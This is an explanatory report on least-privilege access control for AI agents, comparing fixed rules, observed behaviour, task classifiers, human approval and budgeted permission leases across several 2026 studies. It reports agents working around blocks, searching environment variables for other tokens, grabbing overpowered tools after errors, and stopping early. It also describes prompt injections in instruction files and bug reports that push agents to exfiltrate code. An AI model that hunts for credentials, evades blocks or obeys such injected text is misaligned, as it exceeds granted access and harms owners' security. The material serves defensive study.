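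Every narrow grant also requires deciding what the task needs. A wrong decision either blocks legitimate work or leaves unneeded access that an attacker could use. The decision is easy for a nightly backup but much harder for an AI agent.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when someone grants the agent authority, because the agent may discover what it needs only after seeing some results. Different plans for the same task can also require different permissions. In the paper's example, an assistant preparing a report can process the records locally or send them to an outside service, and only the second plan requires permission to disclose them.

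According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), several different minimal grants can be enough for the same task, though people usually treat least privilege as a problem with a single answer. Ranking the grants by risk doesn't always help. For example, Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 of its service's endpoints (the addresses that accept particular kinds of request) and to one that reaches 11.

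Vague instructions make it harder to decide how much access to grant. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports substantial over-privilege in a test of ten leading models, with more errors when requests were incomplete or worded for convenience.

| Method | Who or what decides | When | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | An administrator | Before the task arrives | Blocking unusual but legitimate work |
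| Observed behaviour | A record of earlier runs | After a trial period | Missing a need that didn't arise in the trial |
| Classifier | A model that reads the task description | As the task starts | Misjudging the description, or trusting a false one |
| Human approval | A person | When the agent asks | Approving without reading |

### Fixed rules

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fixed rules hindered 12 coding agents. Each agent attempted 89 command-line tasks three times without restrictions and three times under a strict policy. The policy let the agent contact only listed websites and change files only in a few folders, and it denied administrator rights. It didn't restrict secrets, so the results show how agents cope with refusals in general, not how much a lease would hinder them.

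Every agent's success rate fell under the policy, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose by between 16 and 167.3 percent. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate and the largest rise in cost.

The policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible by forbidding something they required. An organisation might want those tasks refused. But on the other 82, which an agent could still complete within the rules, the overall success rate fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent.

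The agents rarely gave up early. In most of the additional failures, they ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and attributed 97 percent of the added cost to agents working around a block, for example by compiling a missing tool from its source code.

Fixed rules can allow for needs that change during a task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes Portico, a monitor for coding agents that works from a list of extra permissions an agent may request. In its example, an agent changing a timeout setting starts with access to one source file and its test. When the change requires another file on the list, Portico grants access and revokes it once that part of the work is finished. It refuses access to an unrelated notes file. Someone still has to predict which files belong on the list.

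### Observed behaviour

A team can watch which permissions a job uses instead of predicting which it will need. Granite does this before it enforces a policy. But a job may use a permission it doesn't need. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by removing permissions one at a time.

The system checks the instruction files that coding agents read. Suppose a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the instruction file contains an instruction to upload an archive to another server first. A language model translates that instruction into three permissions: to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server. The agent then does the task four times, once with all three permissions and three times with a different one removed. If the renamed function passes its tests when the agent can't connect to the server, the task didn't need the connection,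 and the system marks the file as suspicious.

Shi and colleagues report that the system flagged all 314 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average, which is cheap for an instruction file that rarely changes. Checking would be much harder for an agent that gets a new task with every bug report, because someone would have to write tests for each task first. Each result, like Granite's observations, applies only to the task tested.

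### Noyan's classifier

A classifier can judge a task that nobody has run, because it works from the task's description. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested one on 600 synthetic tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task's label listed which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company.

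Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. For each permission, the model outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1 that the task needs it. The system grants the permission if the score reaches a threshold, which can be higher for riskier permissions.

To compare arrangements, Noyan gave each high-risk permission 3 points, each medium-risk one 2 and each low-risk one 1. An agent with all 15 permissions therefore has an exposure of

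$$4 \times 3 + 8 \times 2 + 3 \times 1 = 31.$$

Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9 percent of this exposure. The classifier alone removed 84.2 percent, and the two together removed 84.4 percent.

These percentages include permissions that the tasks needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 percent. In the arrangement that removed 84.4 percent, 23 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, compared with 21 for the classifier alone. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a usable system should remove needed permissions from fewer than 10 percent of tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall, even in a test this small, because the Wilson method gives an estimated true rate of about 14 to 30 percent for 21 failures in 100.

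With the classifier alone, the average task kept 4.89 points of exposure, of which only 0.53 came from permissions the task didn't need. Stricter settings would therefore remove more and more of the permissions that tasks did need.

The table shows this trade-off for RoBERTa and for Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave six examples instead of training. "Excess" is the average number of points per task from permissions the task didn't need. "Short" is the share of tasks that lost a permission they needed. Precision is the share of grants that were correct, averaged over the permissions. Noyan's standard was at least 0.90.

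| Thresholds for high, medium and low risk | RoBERTa: excess | RoBERTa: short | RoBERTa: precision | Haiku: excess | Haiku: short | Haiku: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.42 | 27% | 0.941 | 0.67 | 22% | 0.895 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.915 | 0.91 | 14% | 0.865 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.63 | 21% | 0.897 | 1.12 | 11% | 0.842 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.65 | 22% | 0.898 | 1.12 | 11% | 0.848 |
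| 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.72 | 18% | 0.885 | 1.26 | 11% | 0.816 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 0.832 | 2.88 | 10% | 0.697 |

No setting of either model met both parts of the standard. Moving RoBERTa from its strictest setting to its loosest reduced the share of tasks that fell short from 27 to 16 percent but more than doubled the excess. Haiku refused less and granted more than RoBERTa. At its loosest setting, 10 percent of tasks still fell short, which is not below the limit, and its precision was far too low.

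A better model might not help much, because some permissions are too coarse. A quarter of RoBERTa's needless grants were for reading the database, a single permission that covers both harmless and sensitive records. In a separate trial, Noyan let a fixed list decide who could send external email and left the other 14 permissions to the classifier. Precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940, and the share of tasks that fell short dropped from 21 to 18 percent.

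#### Poisoned descriptions

The classifier's only evidence is the task description. An attacker who can add to the description can make the task appear to need the publishing token, and even a classifier that works perfectly will grant it. Noyan acknowledges this weakness but tested only honest descriptions, so the 84.4 percent figure does not measure how the system performs under attack.

The classifier chooses the agent's permissions from the task description, so it matters who writes that description. A stranger who files a bug report with the date library can't affect the decision if the maintainers write "answer the new bug report" and the classifier decides before the agent opens the report. But if the workflow pastes the report into the description, the stranger helps choose the agent's permissions.

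The department limits would still apply, and Noyan added fixed rules as a backup to block dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests. These rules changed nothing when the classifier was working. Without it, they reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 percent but blocked 6 to 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks.

Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one of the two permissions in the forbidden pair. The department held both, so the rule removed one in advance. A system that waited until an agent tried to use both could avoid most of these refusals, but Noyan hasn't tested one.

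### Human approval

People can often tell when a request makes no sense if they read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

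These figures come from a vendor's announcement that the classifier would replace most prompts by default. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than a programmer at a company, but that wouldn't easily explain why they got worse during the session.

The announcement also suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude asked them to approve, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A maintainer who approves one release a month may therefore be a better safeguard than one who approves every command the release job runs.

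Too many prompts can also lead people to turn off the protection. By June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had either run it without permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands.

Replacing the person with a classifier brings back wrong refusals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from ordinary internal use. It missed 17 percent of the actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, but the test included only 52 such actions.

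A wrong block usually leads to just one retry, in which the agent tries another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and prompts the user. An automated run has no user to prompt, so the software ends the process instead. A few wrong refusals that would only annoy a programmer could therefore stop a pipeline job.

### Elastic least privilege

With most of these methods, an agent learns that it has asked for too much only when its request is refused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes showing the agent the price of each permission beforehand. The October paper describes a design and illustrates it with a simulation, but nobody has yet built and tested the whole system.

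The agent starts with a few permissions and can lease more, within limits set by its owner. Each lease draws on a budget that refills over time. The planner, which chooses the agent's next action, is given the amount of budget each option would use and can return a permission early so that it stops using the budget. When the budget runs out, the issuer revokes all the leased permissions.

The cost per minute is

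$$\rho = s \sum_{g} h_g w_g$$

where *w* is the power of each leased permission *g*. In the paper's example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and changing settings 9. The factor *h* starts at 1 and grows if the agent makes many requests in a short time, so a burst of requests becomes expensive.

The factor *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. In the example, a session may not combine untrusted text, private data and a way to change things or communicate with the outside, as in the "Rule of Two". The factor is 1.5 for a session with one of these and 3 for a session with two. The issuer refuses to grant the third, however much the agent offers.

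Suppose an agent that can read public bug reports has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The multiplier rises from 1.5 to 3 because writing to a public repository adds a way to communicate with the outside. In the simulation, an agent that read for six minutes, wrote for six and then returned both permissions used 93 units. Leasing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

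The simulation also includes a hostile bug report with instructions for the agent to collect its owner's private code and publish it. The agent leased read access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before its budget ran out, which would be plenty of time to copy the code. The fixed ban on the forbidden combination prevented publication. The budget only limited how much code the agent could read, and Parkinson and colleagues accept that it limits exposure rather than harm.

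The design would also refuse some legitimate work. For example, moving code from a private repository to a public one would require an exception from the owner. An attacker could use up the agent's budget and leave it unable to finish a legitimate task. The issuer can count only the permissions it knows about, so the budget would not cover a forgotten token like the one the PocketOS agent found.

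#### Does showing the cost change what agents do?

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested one part of the idea in a second October paper, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They labelled tools with their privilege level but used no budget, leases or enforcement.

The tasks come from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 544 simulated tasks offers six tools that can each do the job, but three have far more power than it requires. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the company's database. Each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error the first time and works the second. In more than 30 percent of tasks, six of the eleven models tested used a needlessly powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

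The new experiment tested eight models. In some conditions, each tool's description ended with a label such as "write, cost 3/10". In others, the model was instructed to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after a failure. A control condition added an irrelevant note about response times. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, whose safe completions rose most.

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
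|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Irrelevant notes | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved early use of powerful tools but mostly delayed it. In one task, the labelled model tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then switched to a powerful one. When it was also given the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

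The effect of labels varied by model. For GPT-5.2, the instruction alone produced more safe completions than the instruction with labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool in any condition, but without extra help it finished only 19.9 percent of the tasks. It often tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. The study didn't include the newest models, so its percentages may not apply to them.

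The experiment suggests that a failure can push an agent toward more access than it needs. The failures were temporary errors rather than refusals, but agents have reacted to refusals in the same way. The PocketOS agent looked for another token after a credential mismatch. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. An overly narrow lease could therefore lead an agent to an old static credential that somebody forgot to delete.

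### Expired leases and failed issuers

A lease can also expire before the job finishes. Suppose the date library's nightly job has written half of the holiday tables when its credential expires, and its request for a new one fails. The maintainers then have to work out which tables are new, and running the job again may repeat some of its changes. GitGuardian warns of such partial writes and repeated actions, and of errors when two machines' clocks differ, so that a credential has expired by one clock but not the other.

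The company suggests credential lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes for an agent working with a user, 15 to 60 minutes for a background job, and one to six hours for some stages of a longer task. These are a vendor's rules of thumb, not test results. It also advises splitting a long task into stages with separate credentials, so that one broad credential doesn't have to last for hours. A job that writes data should still be safe to run again, for example by building the new tables separately and switching to them only when they are complete.

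The issuer itself may be unavailable. If a job needs two services that each work 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, both will be working only

$$0.999 \times 0.999 \approx 0.998$$

of the time. The job would be unable to run for about 17.5 hours a year instead of about 9. This cost falls on teams that add Vault or a separate broker. GitHub's identity tokens add no new platform, but GitHub reported five incidents of degraded performance in August 2026, without tying them to credentials.

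The delay on each request is usually a smaller problem. Granite made steps 7.9 percent slower, and Noyan cites published figures of 0.6 to 1 second for Claude Haiku to begin an answer. Lost work can matter much more. In *GitInject*, the agents could finish only three of five ordinary tasks with the full set of defences in place.

### Old keys and the first credential

A job on GitHub can use its identity token to get a lease, but no platform provides such a token to a maintainer testing the same script on a laptop. The maintainer has to log in to the lease issuer each time or store a credential for the issuer on the laptop. A stored credential might be more dangerous than the secret it replaced, because anyone who has it can use it to request other secrets.

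Some outside services accept only static keys. If the calendar service is one of them, the maintainers can't lease its key, but they can bind it to one job or put it behind a broker. GitGuardian recommends giving each such exception an owner, a narrow scope and a regular review, because exceptions tend to become permanent. The company counted 28.65 million hardcoded secrets added to public code on GitHub in 2025, but it sells products to address this problem, and its count doesn't cover secrets in a pipeline's store.

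During a migration, a team has to maintain both systems. GitGuardian advises starting with the most powerful and widely used static keys. The date library's maintainers would move the publishing token first and perhaps the cloud backup key next. They could leave the calendar key for last. They should delete each old secret once its replacement works.

### Trying a restriction before enforcing it

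A team can find many wrong refusals before they block any work by first running a new rule in a trial mode. The system applies the rule to every request and logs those it would have refused, but lets them all through. GitHub's evaluate mode does this for rules on who and what may start a workflow. Noyan describes a similar mode for the classifier, in which a mistaken decision only adds an entry to a log.

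GitHub planned the same approach for a firewall around its runners. The firewall would first record every outgoing request, along with the job, step and command that made it. An organisation could use this record to list the websites its workflows need, then block the rest.

A team can start filling the log without waiting for real failures. Before testing any agents, Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's reference solution under their strict policy. The solution still worked for 50 tasks, but for another 32 they had to write a different one that complied. The agents' success rate later fell by 2 points on the 50 tasks and by 15.8 points on the 32. The date library's maintainers could likewise run their existing release script against a test registry under the proposed rules to see where it fails.

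Like Granite's observation mode, a trial doesn't stop an attack, and it logs only the requests made while it runs. If the maintainers renew a signing certificate once a year, they should run that job during the trial so that its requests are logged before they turn enforcement on.

An agent's needs continue to change afterwards. Under elastic least privilege, if an agent leased the same permission for most of its recent tasks, the system would suggest adding it to the permissions the agent always holds. It would also suggest removing permissions the agent had stopped using. The owner would decide, because frequent use doesn't make a permission safe for the agent to hold all the time.
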